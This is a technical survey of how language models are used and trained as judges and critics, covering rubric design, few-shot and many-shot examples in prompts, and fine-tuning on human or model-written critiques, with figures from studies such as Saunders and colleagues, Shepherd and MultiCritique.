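The evidence that complexity hurts is weaker. GPT-4o agreed least with people (τ = 0.44) on the essays whose rubric combined many intricate sub-criteria into a single score. It reached 0.70 and 0.63 on two other sets of essays with simpler rubrics. But the essays differed too, so some may have been harder to grade. Splitting an overall score into parts didn't reliably help. In the instruction-following task, GPT-4o matched people better when it gave one overall score (0.54) than when it answered separate questions (0.46). One possible reason is that the total was the share of "yes" answers, which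 gives a trivial requirement the same weight as an essential one.

Han and Kim tried to find the parts of a rubric that most needed rewriting. Their method uses no human ratings:

1. A model splits the annotators' guidelines into small criteria.
2. Five judges mark sample answers as passing or failing each criterion.
3. A program picks out the criteria on which the judges disagree most.
4. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrites those criteria after reading the disputed answers and the judges' reasons.

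On news summaries, the rewriting raised the judges' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.58 to 0.65. Rewriting an equal number of other criteria in the same way left alpha at 0.57, so the program's choice of criteria mattered. But the judges' agreement with the human experts did not improve. Its τ was 0.501 before and 0.494 after, a difference well within chance. On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement rose enough to pass the tests the researchers had set in advance.

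Han and Kim suggest a reason, which an invented example illustrates. Suppose a guideline asks that a summary contain only important information, and five judges disagree about whether a colourful quotation counts. The editing model adds that quotations are unimportant, and the judges now agree. If the human annotators considered quotations important, all five judges are now wrong. Their earlier disagreement showed where the guideline was ambiguous, but not what the annotators meant. A few human ratings of summaries with quotations would show that.

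The researchers also had the editing model rewrite the guidelines once without telling it where the judges disagreed. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset, so improving the wording of a reasonable rubric may not be worth much effort with current models.

### Asking for expert criticism

All of these experiments measured verdicts, but *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) examined the critiques themselves. The model Gemma 3 27B reviewed 600 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, once with ordinary reviewing instructions and once with an "expert" prompt that put more weight on experienced reviewers' concerns, such as the importance of the problem, the fit between claims and evidence, and alternative explanations. Gemma also labelled every weakness and question in its own reviews and in the human ones.

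| Feature of the reviews | Human | Ordinary prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of argument behind each weakness (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| How far questions connect several parts of the paper (five levels) | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Weaknesses about concepts, significance or limitations | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Questions that point towards a revision | 44% | 36% | 31% |

A weakness scores 1 for depth if it is a bare claim, 2 if it cites evidence, 3 if it explains why the evidence matters, and more if it adds background or deals with a counterargument. Gemma already argued its points more fully than people did, and the expert prompt increased the difference. The prompt closed less than half of the gap between Gemma and people in the topics their weaknesses covered, and it made Gemma's questions less useful for guiding revision.

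The exact size of the increase in depth is uncertain, because Gemma's labels for whether a weakness was properly reasoned agreed only weakly with a human checker's (kappa = 0.31). The comparison also doesn't show that the expert prompt produced worse reviews, since an author might welcome fuller arguments and the researchers didn't measure whether the criticisms were true. But the prompt didn't make Gemma criticise as the human reviewers did. The human reviewers often stated a weakness with little supporting argument, which suggests that much of their skill lay in choosing which weaknesses to raise, and a list of expert concerns gives no guidance on that choice.

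### "Insightful"

Some criteria are hard to write down at all. Suppose the editors of a science magazine nearly always agree on which answers to readers' questions are insightful, but can't fully explain how they decide. A reader asks why buses on a busy route so often arrive in pairs, and two answers come in:

> A late bus finds more people waiting at each stop, so it falls further behind. The bus after it finds fewer people and catches up.

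> Buses pair up through a complex interplay of traffic, weather and human behaviour, much as a living organism balances many systems at once.

The editors all prefer the first. A developer could ask a model which answer is more insightful, and a strong model might well choose correctly, since it has seen the word in many contexts. But the prompt does nothing to correct the model where its idea of insight differs from the editors'. Liu and colleagues raise a similar concern about G-Eval, which scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher than human-written ones even when people preferred the latter. One explanation they offer is that a model may apply the same idea of quality when it judges as when it writes.

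A panel of judges wouldn't necessarily reveal the difference either. In Han and Kim's sample data, the five judges agreed more closely on whether a chat reply was engaging (alpha = 0.67) than on whether it was understandable (0.47), although "engaging" seems the vaguer word. The samples were small and the two scales differed, but judges can evidently agree on a vague criterion that no one has defined.

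So the developer defines an insightful answer as one that gives a non-obvious explanation connecting several factors. The answer about living organisms fits this definition about as well as the good one does. The developer adds that the answer must show how each factor leads to the next, which rules out the answer about organisms. A third answer is that even randomly spaced buses would often come close together, so some pairs need no special cause. The editors love it, but it fails the definition because it has no chain of factors. The developer can add an exception for it, and another for the next unexpected answer, but each exception makes the rubric more complex.

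Items written for a particular question, as in PRBench, avoid the definition. An editor could write "explains that a late bus picks up more passengers and so falls further behind", and a judge could check that quite reliably. But an answer gets no credit for the point about random spacing unless the editor has already thought of it, and an insight is often something the editor hasn't thought of.

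The editors can still help without a definition. If they label a hundred answers, the developer can try several wordings of the prompt and keep the one that makes the model's verdicts match theirs most often. The model's reasons are harder to check because the editors have no stated standard to compare them with, though they may recognise a good reason when they read one. The chosen prompt also contains only what the developer wrote into it, so to convey the rest of what the editors know, the developer has to show the model some of the labelled answers.

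## Criteria shown through examples in the prompt

The magazine's editors can label insightful answers even though they can't define what makes an answer insightful. A developer can copy some of their labelled answers into the prompt, each with the verdict or critique the editors would want. Researchers call a prompt with a handful of examples few-shot and one with dozens or hundreds many-shot.

### What an example conveys

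Suppose a developer wants a code critic to report serious faults and leave out nitpicks. "Report only serious faults" is easy to write, but programmers disagree about what is serious. Two examples make the boundary clearer. The first contains the faulty version of `open_safe` and this critique:

> "/safedir_other/x" gets in, because the check compares characters. Compare whole folder names. Score: 1 out of 3.

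The second contains a repaired version and a shorter critique:

```
def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([full, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

> No serious faults. Score: 3 out of 3.

`realpath` resolves a link to its actual target, so this version closes both holes. It still has no comments, and its error message doesn't include the reason the path was refused. The critique leaves out these two flaws, which a fussy reviewer would mention, and so places them below the threshold for criticism.

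A model could infer from this pair that a critique should name an input that gets through, then give the cause and the fix. It could also infer that code with small flaws can get full marks and that a critic may approve an answer, as some of the examples in *Constitutional AI* did.

Omissions from an example can also mislead. Somebody with access to the folder could replace a file with a link after the code checks it but before the code opens it. The second example doesn't mention this weakness, just as it doesn't mention a missing comment, but perhaps only because the developer never thought of the weakness.

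Neither example adds much knowledge of security. A model without the concept of a link won't learn it from these critiques, and it will miss similar holes in other code. Examples add more when they concern the question under review. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) suggests that a teacher without a written solution can instead give the model full-mark answers from students, since those contain the solution.

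### A shift in strictness

In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) tested how much four examples add to written instructions. They put 1,124 questions about human rights to four chatbots, and annotators labelled each answer by whether it was aligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The threshold for "misaligned" is hard to guess from the Declaration alone. When asked whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily because of crime statistics, ChatGPT said yes, but added that more patrols should mean more protection, not more harassment. The annotators labelled this answer "misaligned".

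Four models then judged the 3,356 answers that people had labelled either aligned or misaligned. One prompt gave brief instructions, and a second listed the Declaration's principles and explained the rating scale. A third added four examples, one clear and one borderline for each label. The models returned a label and a rating from 1 to 9 without reasons, so the results cover only their verdicts. Each cell gives precision and then recall for the label "misaligned".

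| Judge | Brief instructions | Detailed instructions | Detailed, with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.86 / 0.81 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.79 | 0.86 / 0.77 |
| Fanar | 0.87 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.45 |

The examples made the first three judges slightly less likely to flag an answer and made Fanar, a model from Qatar, much more likely to do so. Raad and colleagues conclude that examples mostly change how strict a judge is and do little to improve how well it detects violations. Grok fits this conclusion well, with 18 fewer false alarms but 29 more missed violations. Gemini fits less well because it made 50 fewer false alarms and missed only 8 more violations. Fanar's figures are less certain because its safety filter blocked about a third of the requests.

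The judges also chose a label for 711 answers that people had called partly aligned. With detailed instructions, GPT-4o-mini called 62% of them misaligned and Fanar 9%. With the four examples, the figures were 59% and 24%, and the four judges kept the same order from strictest to most lenient, so the examples evidently didn't give them a common threshold.

The examples also changed how the judges used the 1-to-9 rating scale. Without examples, Grok and Gemini gave a large share of answers a 1, and Fanar favoured 3. The ratings spread out more when the prompt included examples. No person had rated the answers on this scale, so it's unclear whether the wider spread was more accurate.

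### Help on one criterion, harm on another

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges hate speech without censoring it. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models, most of them from 2024, with experts who had scored such replies for relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability for use without editing. The models returned only scores or choices, so this study too is evidence about verdicts.

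When the models scored single replies, the few-shot prompt contained one example of every score. The models' average agreement with the experts, measured by a version of kappa that penalises near misses less, was 0.022 without examples and 0.018 with them. With examples, it rose from about 0.02 to 0.03 for relevance and fell from about 0.03 to 0.02 for aggressiveness. When the models chose the better of two replies to the same message, examples lowered the average kappa from 0.073 to 0.054, a statistically significant drop. Individual models' results changed more. For example, Mixtral 8×22B's kappa on this task rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for relevance and fell from 0.12 to 0.02 for aggressiveness.

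These differences are between poor judges, and better ones might respond differently. Four of the twelve models gave every reply a score of 1 in nearly every test, even when the prompt included an example of each score. The examples may also have been badly matched to the task, because they came from machine-written replies while the replies under review were written by people. Showing one example per score may lead a model to assume that all scores are equally common, but the experts gave no reply a 5 for relevance or coherence.

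Results for newer models are mixed too. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 20 datasets of human labels. A judge passes the test if replacing one of three human labels with the judge's label doesn't lower agreement by more than a small margin. Judges passed in 37.3% of 201 judge-dataset pairs without examples in the prompt, and in 35.3% with them. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro's passes rose from 13 to 16 out of 20, while GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 7 to 5 out of 17. Adding more examples helped on some datasets but not on others.

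An older experiment suggests that labelled examples may help more outside the prompt than in it. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, tested three models on 29 judging tasks. They added one example of each label to the prompt, choosing from cases on which the human evaluators agreed. The models' agreement with people changed by less than 2% on average, though it changed a great deal on some tasks.

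They then kept the prompt unchanged and corrected the verdicts afterwards, using up to 100 labelled cases per task. In effect, their method replaces each of the judge's labels with the human label that most often accompanied it. In one medical task, the models repeatedly gave "non-serious" where a nurse chose "not medical". The substitution raised agreement with the nurse from 5–11% to 68–80%.

Some of the gains probably come from predicting the most common label. On the fluency of summaries, for instance, agreement rose from below 5% to about 80% for all three models. The method is also of little use for a critic, because it can replace the label "non-serious" but the critique would still explain why the case was not serious.

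### A hundred examples

A model given only a few examples may learn as much from their quirks as from the criteria they illustrate. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, tested whether many more examples would make a model's ratings more consistent. Llama 3 70B answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 10 and gave a reason. Without examples, nearly half of GPT-4o's ratings changed when the team had it rate the same answers again.

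The team filled the prompt with example gradings that GPT-4o had produced earlier without seeing any examples itself. Each example contained a problem, Llama's answer, and GPT-4o's rating and rationale. For each of 200 test items, the team drew examples at random, repeatedly doubling the number up to a stated maximum of 128, although the paper's discussion of limitations also mentions results for 256 and 512. The more examples the prompt contained, the more often two runs gave the same rating.

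They also tried a prompt that listed problems and answers without ratings or rationales, followed by four complete examples. Lengthening the list hardly affected consistency. Because the list lacked both ratings and rationales, the comparison doesn't show which of the two had made the difference.

Song and colleagues argue that consistency matters more in a judge than perfect accuracy, which is hard to achieve. But their examples could produce consistency without accuracy. If GPT-4o had given most answers a 9, right or wrong, a prompt containing a hundred 9s would make another 9 likely. The ratings would become more consistent, but wrong answers would still get high marks. GSM8K includes the correct solutions, so a researcher could check whether wrong answers received lower ratings.

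The team instead had GPT-4o compare the gradings it had written with and without examples and choose the better one. Its choices depended partly on the order of the two gradings and on which one was labeled "A", so the team swapped the order and the labels and combined the results. The gradings written with examples won more often, and their advantage grew with the number of examples.

This comparison included the written reasons, so it is some evidence about critiques. But GPT-4o supplied the examples, wrote both sets of gradings and picked the winners, and it might have preferred gradings that were longer or closer to its usual style. The study shows that examples made GPT-4o more consistent and that GPT-4o preferred the reasons it wrote with them, but it can't show that the grading became more correct.

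Studies using human labels leave open how many examples to use. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026), which had models judge whether documents were relevant to a search, found that adding human-judged examples didn't steadily help and could hurt beyond a certain number. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes an experiment by McKechnie and colleagues that compared seven ways of choosing examples for a similar task. They recommended using many examples, all from the same search as the document being judged, but tested only one small Llama model.

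### Examples from a human critic

The clearest evidence that human examples can improve the content of criticism comes from translation. Professional annotators mark each faulty passage in a translation, name the type of error and say how severe it is. In *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro examples of annotators' work and had it annotate translations in the same way. Its output makes specific claims about where the errors are but doesn't explain them.

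In the best method tested, the model read how one annotator had marked other systems' German translations of an English sentence, then reviewed a new translation of the same sentence. F1 measures how well the model's marks matched the annotator's, character by character.

| Examples in the prompt | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled among sentences | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Same sentence, same annotator | 0.46 | 0.57 |
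| Same sentence, different annotator | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Examples from the same sentence add knowledge of the subject by showing which words are hard to translate and which attempts failed. To test whether the model was just copying errors from the examples, Finkelstein and colleagues wrote a program that marked a passage as wrong whenever an example had. This program scored only 0.28 and 0.37. The model also found errors that no example contained, and accepted some passages that were wrong in an example but right in the new translation.

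The gain disappeared when the examples came from a different annotator. Annotators matched each other's marks with an F1 of only 0.35 to 0.39. So the higher scores partly reflect imitation of one person, which is useful if that person is a good critic. Performance kept improving up to 7 examples for German and 12 for Chinese, and adding examples from other sentences did not help further.

This method suits a fixed set of test questions, because people can criticise several answers to each question once and reuse those criticisms. A critic won't have such examples for new questions. The magazine's editors, for instance, would lack them whenever a reader asked something new.

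### Choosing the examples

A developer choosing labelled examples for a judge's prompt has to decide how many good and bad answers to include. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this choice on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared answers about short videos with the correct answers and accepted or rejected them. Each prompt contained four examples. The researchers varied how many were acceptances and had the model judge the same 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA.

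| Acceptances among the four examples | Accepted, NExT-QA | Accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human annotators | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three acceptances among its examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 of the NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected only 7. Examples that were mostly rejections had no comparable effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the extra acceptances reinforced the judge's existing bias towards acceptance. But only one set of examples had three acceptances, and it also contained a different mix of questions. The judge was weak too, since its kappa with the human annotators never exceeded 0.36. Still, balancing the examples takes no extra effort and guards against the natural habit of choosing good answers as illustrations.

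A critic that has seen only flawed answers might invent a fault in a sound one. A developer may still favour flawed answers as examples, because their critiques are more instructive to read than "No serious faults". The experiment found no harm from extra rejections, but its judge only had to say yes or no.

Relying on a single example is risky. With one example, the judge accepted between 53% and 71% of the NExT-QA test answers, depending on which example the researchers drew. The model answering the questions saw the same examples, so not all of that spread comes from the judge. With four examples, the range was only 54% to 58%, apart from the set with three acceptances.

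Studies agree less about which answers make the best examples. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes GUIDE, a method that favours graded answers near the boundary between two scores. *Bridging the Gap* (2025), which tested how well models predict people's labels, got its best results from examples that resembled the new text. Choosing examples on which annotators disagreed gave inconsistent results.

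These findings are compatible, because an answer that everyone agrees just fails shows where the pass mark is, while one that annotators disagree about has no clear label to learn from. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) chose up to ten graded answers that met different combinations of the rubric's criteria, which is sensible when the criteria are already written down.

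The order of the examples can also matter. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which reordering the same examples changed a model's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. *Bridging the Gap* found little difference between a random order and a planned one. A developer can check whether order affects a critic with little effort, by shuffling the examples and rerunning the critic on answers with known labels.

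### Long prompts and unwanted habits

In Song and colleagues' study, a prompt with 4 graded examples was about 2,200 tokens long, and one with 128 was about 51,000. (The paper labels these figures both as characters and as tokens, but only tokens fits the length of the examples.) Grading 200 answers with the longer prompt would require processing about 10 million tokens. A developer can avoid much of this processing by using the same examples every time, because many systems can store the results of processing an unchanged opening and reuse them. Choosing new examples for each answer prevents much of that reuse. School mathematics problems are short, and a few examples of long programs or research papers could fill the same space.

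Examples can also teach habits that the developer didn't intend. *MedUPS* (2026), a study of models diagnosing uncommon medical cases, put five solved cases in the prompt, each with the answer but no reasoning. Accuracy fell for every open model and for both versions of a leading commercial one. The models probably copied the short form and reasoned less, since accuracy fell most for those that normally reasoned at length. A critic could pick up the same habit from examples that contain only verdicts, though the study covered only diagnosis. If the examples include reasons but each names only one fault, the critic may stop after finding one.

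*Hybrid Pooling* proposes a way to avoid long prompts. A model reads the documents that people have judged, then writes a short account of what makes a document relevant to that search and instructions for judging new ones. This text replaces the examples in the prompt. For the science magazine, a model might read the editors' labelled answers and write that the editors prefer answers that trace a cause step by step. The editors could read and correct that rule, which is hard to do with a set of examples. But the answer about randomly spaced buses would still fail under this rule, as it did under the developer's definition.

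## Fine-tuning on written critiques

If the magazine's editors have commented on several thousand answers, only a fraction of their comments will fit in a prompt. Supervised fine-tuning can use all of them without anyone having to define "insightful" first.

### The supervised loss

A developer collects records that each contain a question x, an answer y and a critique c. Training lowers the supervised loss, the sum of −log π(cₜ | x, y, c₁…cₜ₋₁) over the critique's tokens, averaged over all the records. The developer masks the question and the answer, leaving their tokens out of the sum. Many of the answers in a critic's training data are wrong, and without masking the model would also learn to write them.

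Saunders and colleagues used addition problems as one of their practice tasks. In one record, the question is 505579 + 900050, the answer is 1505629, and the critique amounts to "Digit 6 should be 4", counting from the right. If the untrained model gives "6" a probability of 0.2, "4" a probability of 0.5, and the other three words probabilities near 1, its loss on this critique is −ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 2.3. If training raises the first two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.33.

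This formula gives every token of a critique the same weight. Only "6" and "4" express the criticism here, and in a critique of a whole paragraph most tokens are ordinary phrasing. A model can therefore lower its loss a good deal by learning how critics write, without getting better at finding faults.

### One model, several tasks

Much of the later work on critics builds on work by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI. Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the model gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it was a video game. They trained a single model on all the tasks below so that the critic would have all the knowledge the answering model had.

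| Task | Given | The model writes | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Text and question | A summary | 6,235 |
| Detect flaws | The same, with a summary | Yes or no | 31,279 |
| Critique | The same, with a summary | One flaw | 15,277 |
| Rate a critique | The same, with a summary and a critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful | 41,724 |
| Revise | The same, with a summary and, half the time, a critique | A better summary | 14,323 |

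The model also learned from about 19,000 critiques of other question-answering and summarising work.

The team collected the data in rounds. Workers first wrote questions and summaries, and the team trained a model on them. Workers then criticised that model's summaries. Each critique had to describe one specific flaw, and the worker often rewrote the summary to fix it before moving on to the next flaw. The team then trained a new model on all the data collected so far and had it write 8 to 16 critiques of each summary. Workers marked which of these were valid and helpful. Because the team worked in rounds, the critic learned from mistakes that models like itself had made.

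To test whether the critiques were useful, the team had workers look for flaws in summaries by the model, honest summaries by people, and the summaries with planted flaws. Workers who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than workers who saw none, and took about as long. On the model's own summaries, workers found flaws in 78% with critiques, up from 54% without, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws found also rose. In an earlier trial, workers found 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

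Workers edited only 15% of the critiques they took from the model, so they may have reported more flaws only because they accepted whatever critiques they were shown. The planted flaws were a check on this, and workers with help found more of them. Workers with help also produced 0.96 valid critiques per summary, as judged by the summary's author, compared with 0.62 without help.

The critic learned from the same group of workers it later helped. Imitation can still be useful, because one worker overlooks flaws that another would mention. But as Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, a model trained only to imitate is unlikely to write a critique that none of the workers would have written.

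Workers judged the fine-tuned critic's critiques helpful more often than those of an InstructGPT model, which was built from the same pretrained model but prompted with instructions or a few examples. They still rated human critiques well above both. One published sample suggests why. The critic wrote five distinct critiques of a summary about Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, and all five were about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". Two of them also suggested the wrong correction.

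### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't describe

A critic may have information about a flaw that it leaves out of its critique. Suppose a model has written two summaries of a detective story. Summary A names the wrong murderer, and summary B leaves out a minor character. When asked whether each contains a flaw, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. Someone who relies on these probabilities picks B, the better summary. The model then writes in its critiques that A could be more concise and that B omits a character. A reader who relies on the critiques dismisses the first, confirms the second, and picks A.

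Saunders and colleagues call the difference between these two ways of choosing the discriminator-critique gap. They measured it together with the model's ability to generate answers:

- For generation, they took the average quality of the model's answers.
- For discrimination, they took the quality of the better of two answers according to the model's yes-or-no probabilities.
- For critique, they took the quality of the better of two answers according to the model's critiques, after a person had judged whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was.

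Scoring generation, discrimination and critique on one scale makes them comparable. If critique scores higher than generation, a person can use the model's critiques to improve on its average answer. If discrimination scores higher than critique, the model leaves something out of its critiques that it uses when giving yes-or-no answers.

Models did better at discrimination than at critique on summaries, whatever the model's size, and on a type of logic puzzle. They did better at critique on addition and on multiple-choice reading questions, partly because a program checked every critique on those tasks against the truth. If a model guessed that digit 3 was wrong when it was right, the program ignored the guess. Discrimination had no such check, so the comparison favours critiques, which makes the gap on summaries more striking. Giving people eight critiques of each summary instead of one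 narrowed that gap but did not seem to close it.

The researchers suggest that the models could detect flaws they didn't mention, but could not establish this. The discriminator may only have picked up on a careless worker's style, and the people who decided which summary was better came from the group that had missed most of the planted flaws. The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, so they also could not tell whether better training would close the gap. The models date from 2022, so the size of the gap may be quite different now.

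### From human critics to model-written critiques

Paying people to write tens of thousands of critiques is expensive, so in 2023 developers looked for cheaper sources. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trained a critic at Meta on about 8,000 critiques. Expert annotators wrote 1,317 of them, at a quoted price of $8 each. The rest came from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where the team treated a post as the question, a comment as the answer and a reply to the comment as the critique.

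Most replies on a forum aren't critiques, so the team kept only those that contained phrases such as "incorrect" or "beg to differ", or that had led the commenter to edit the answer. A reply that called an answer wrong also had to have more votes than the answer. Some of the critiques in the training data were still rough. One tells a programmer that he is "obviously wrong" about a feature of Internet Explorer, then asks someone to kill the browser.

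The annotators who wrote the critiques saw the correct answer beside the faulty one, which made errors easier to spot. The critic has to work without the correct answer, so it may have learned from some of these critiques to assert errors that it had no way to detect.

Shepherd was a fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, a small open model. People compared its critiques of 352 answers with those of other models. It tied with ChatGPT, with a win rate of 49.6%, and beat SelFee, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, with a win rate of 59.7%. Shepherd beat SelFee even though SelFee had learned from 178,000 records produced by ChatGPT, which included some of the test questions. This is reasonable evidence that a small set of carefully chosen critiques can beat a much larger set written by a model. Shepherd was wrong more often than ChatGPT about whether answers were correct, but it made up for this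 with more critiques that earned the highest grade for useful suggestions.

The highest grades required a correct verdict, but a critique with a correct verdict could still make false claims. One answer said that frogs eat insects and that some species also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar, while the reference answer mentioned only insects. Three other models approved the answer. Shepherd called it inaccurate, but also claimed that some frog species live mainly on plants, fruits and vegetables, which is less accurate than anything in the answer.

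CritiqueLLM and Prometheus, two other critics from 2023, were trained on critiques from GPT-4. Prometheus also takes a rubric and a reference answer as input, so a user can change the criteria without retraining it. In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later compared the Prometheus training data with two other sets of GPT-4 critiques, Auto-J and UltraFeedback, and with their own set, MultiCritique. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model, InternLM2-7B, separately on each set.

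They tested verdicts on CriticBench, which has 3,825 questions with right and wrong answers from various models. They tested the critiques themselves on CRITICEVAL, their group's earlier benchmark, in which GPT-4 grades each critique from 1 to 10 using a human-corrected critique as a guide.

| Training critiques | Verdicts (F1, %) | Critiques (grade out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 3.73 |
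| Auto-J | 67.8 | 3.56 |
| UltraFeedback | 58.7 | 4.42 |
| Prometheus data | 49.8 | 2.54 |
| MultiCritique | 75.2 | 5.71 |

All four training sets improved the verdicts, but two of them did not improve the critiques. Auto-J nearly tripled the verdict score but made the critiques slightly worse. The comparison puts Prometheus at a disadvantage because neither benchmark supplies the rubrics and reference answers it requires. Lan and colleagues therefore trained the model to write these before writing the critique.

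CritiqueLLM, tested as released, also gave better verdicts but worse critiques than a general chat model of similar size. It scored 67.7 for verdicts and 3.88 for critiques, while Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had no special training as a critic, scored 45.7 and 5.47. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was newer, so part of its lead in writing critiques may come from a better base model.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

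Lan and colleagues object to using GPT-4 as the only teacher because its critiques contain mistakes, which the student then learns. If, for example, GPT-4 wrongly complains about read-only access in one out of five reviews of functions like `open_safe`, the student minimises its supervised loss by making the same complaint equally often. Correct critiques can also cause new errors. If GPT-4 describes a hole that the student is too weak to recognise, the student may learn only that critiques of such code tend to mention a hole.

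Their remedy is to pool critiques from several models and check each claim before training on it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect 10,700 questions covering 123 kinds of task. Eleven models answer them, and a reward model helps pick a poor, a middling and a good answer to each, which gives about 32,100 answers.
2. GPT-4 writes a description of the task, criteria for that particular question, and a reference answer.
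3. Four models criticise each answer separately: GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B. Each critique is a list of flaws, with a location, an explanation, a suggested fix, a criterion and a severity for each.
4. GPT-4 reads all four lists and sorts every item into one of seven quality categories.
5. GPT-4 merges the sound items into one critique, corrects or drops the others, and adds an overall verdict.

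The models criticise separately because the researchers had found that models which see each other's critiques tend to converge and miss more.

The student learns to write the material from step 2 as well as the critique. As Lan, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log p_θ(CIᵢ, Cᵢ | qᵢ, rᵢ),

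where N is the number of records, p_θ the probability that the model with weights θ gives to a text, q the question, r the answer under review, C the critique and CI the task description, criteria and reference answer. A critic trained this way first writes out criteria for the question and then applies them. A user can at least read these criteria, although they don't necessarily account for everything in the critique that follows.

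The trained model scored 5.71 for its critiques, the best result in the table above, but pooling seems to have contributed little to that score. In a separate test, the team trained models on the lists of flaws alone. The model trained on the pooled lists scored 5.17, and the one trained on GPT-4's lists scored 5.07. Removing the task description, criteria and reference answer had a larger effect, lowering the score from 5.71 to 5.12. Pooling helped more when other models used the critiques to revise mathematics and code. With the pooled critic, 20.9% of the revisions passed, compared with 18.4% with the critic that had learned from GPT-4 alone.

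The difference was probably small partly because GPT-4 still filtered out the claims it classified as unsound. If it classifies read-only access as a fault, it will probably keep that complaint whichever model makes it. GPT-4 also graded the results, which may have favored critiques that resembled its own, though the human-corrected references should have limited this.

Lan and colleagues then added a stage of reinforcement learning. They used GPT-4's sorting of the items to pair better and worse critiques of the same answer. Four small models each revised the answer eight times with each critique, and a reward model scored the revisions. The team kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average. They trained a reward model for critiques on the remaining 19,700 pairs and used it to train the critic with PPO. The critique grade rose from 5.71 to 6.07. Without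 the check on revisions, it fell to 4.84, so GPT-4's sorting was evidently not reliable enough on its own.

The finished 7-billion-parameter critic came close to GPT-4 on verdicts, scoring 75.7 on CriticBench to GPT-4's 78.8. Its critiques scored well below GPT-4's, at 6.07 to 7.90. In a preliminary test, the same data brought only limited gains to the larger Qwen2.5-72B, which already did better than GPT-4 on both benchmarks. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

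The benefit of this training levelled off after about 12,000 examples. When the team removed every mathematics and code critique from the training data, the model still scored 88.4 on judging mathematics, compared with 88.6 with the full data and 59.5 for the starting model. It probably learned little mathematics from the critiques in either case, but it may have learned to use the mathematics it already knew when judging an answer.

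### Filtering a model's own critiques

Developers of the strongest models have no stronger model to use as a teacher. *Critique-RL* uses reinforcement learning instead. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a model write its own training critiques and filter them using human preferences. Their method, Critic-RM, produces a reward model that writes a critique of an answer and then gives the answer a numerical score.

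The training data consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. Some labels come from people, and for mathematics problems the better answer is the one that reaches the correct result. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each answer, each ending in a score from 1 to 10. A pair stays in the data only if the answer labelled better has the higher average score. For example, if the first answer averages 7 and the second averages 6, the pair stays only if the first was labelled better.

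The pair in this example still includes a critique that gave the worse answer an 8. To deal with such cases, Yu and colleagues tried two ways of refining the remaining critiques. In one, Llama grades the critiques and the team keeps the best two for each answer. In the other, Llama merges the ten critiques into summaries of the points they share.

The model then learns to write critiques and to score answers at the same time. Its loss is

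λ ℓ_c + (1 − λ) ℓ_r,

where ℓ_c is the supervised loss on the critiques. The second part, ℓ_r, is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores that the model gives the better and the worse answer after reading its critique of each. During the first pass through the data λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass λ falls steadily to 0.1. The team chose this schedule because critique writing benefits from repeated practice, while reward models tend to overfit when they see the same pairs more than once.

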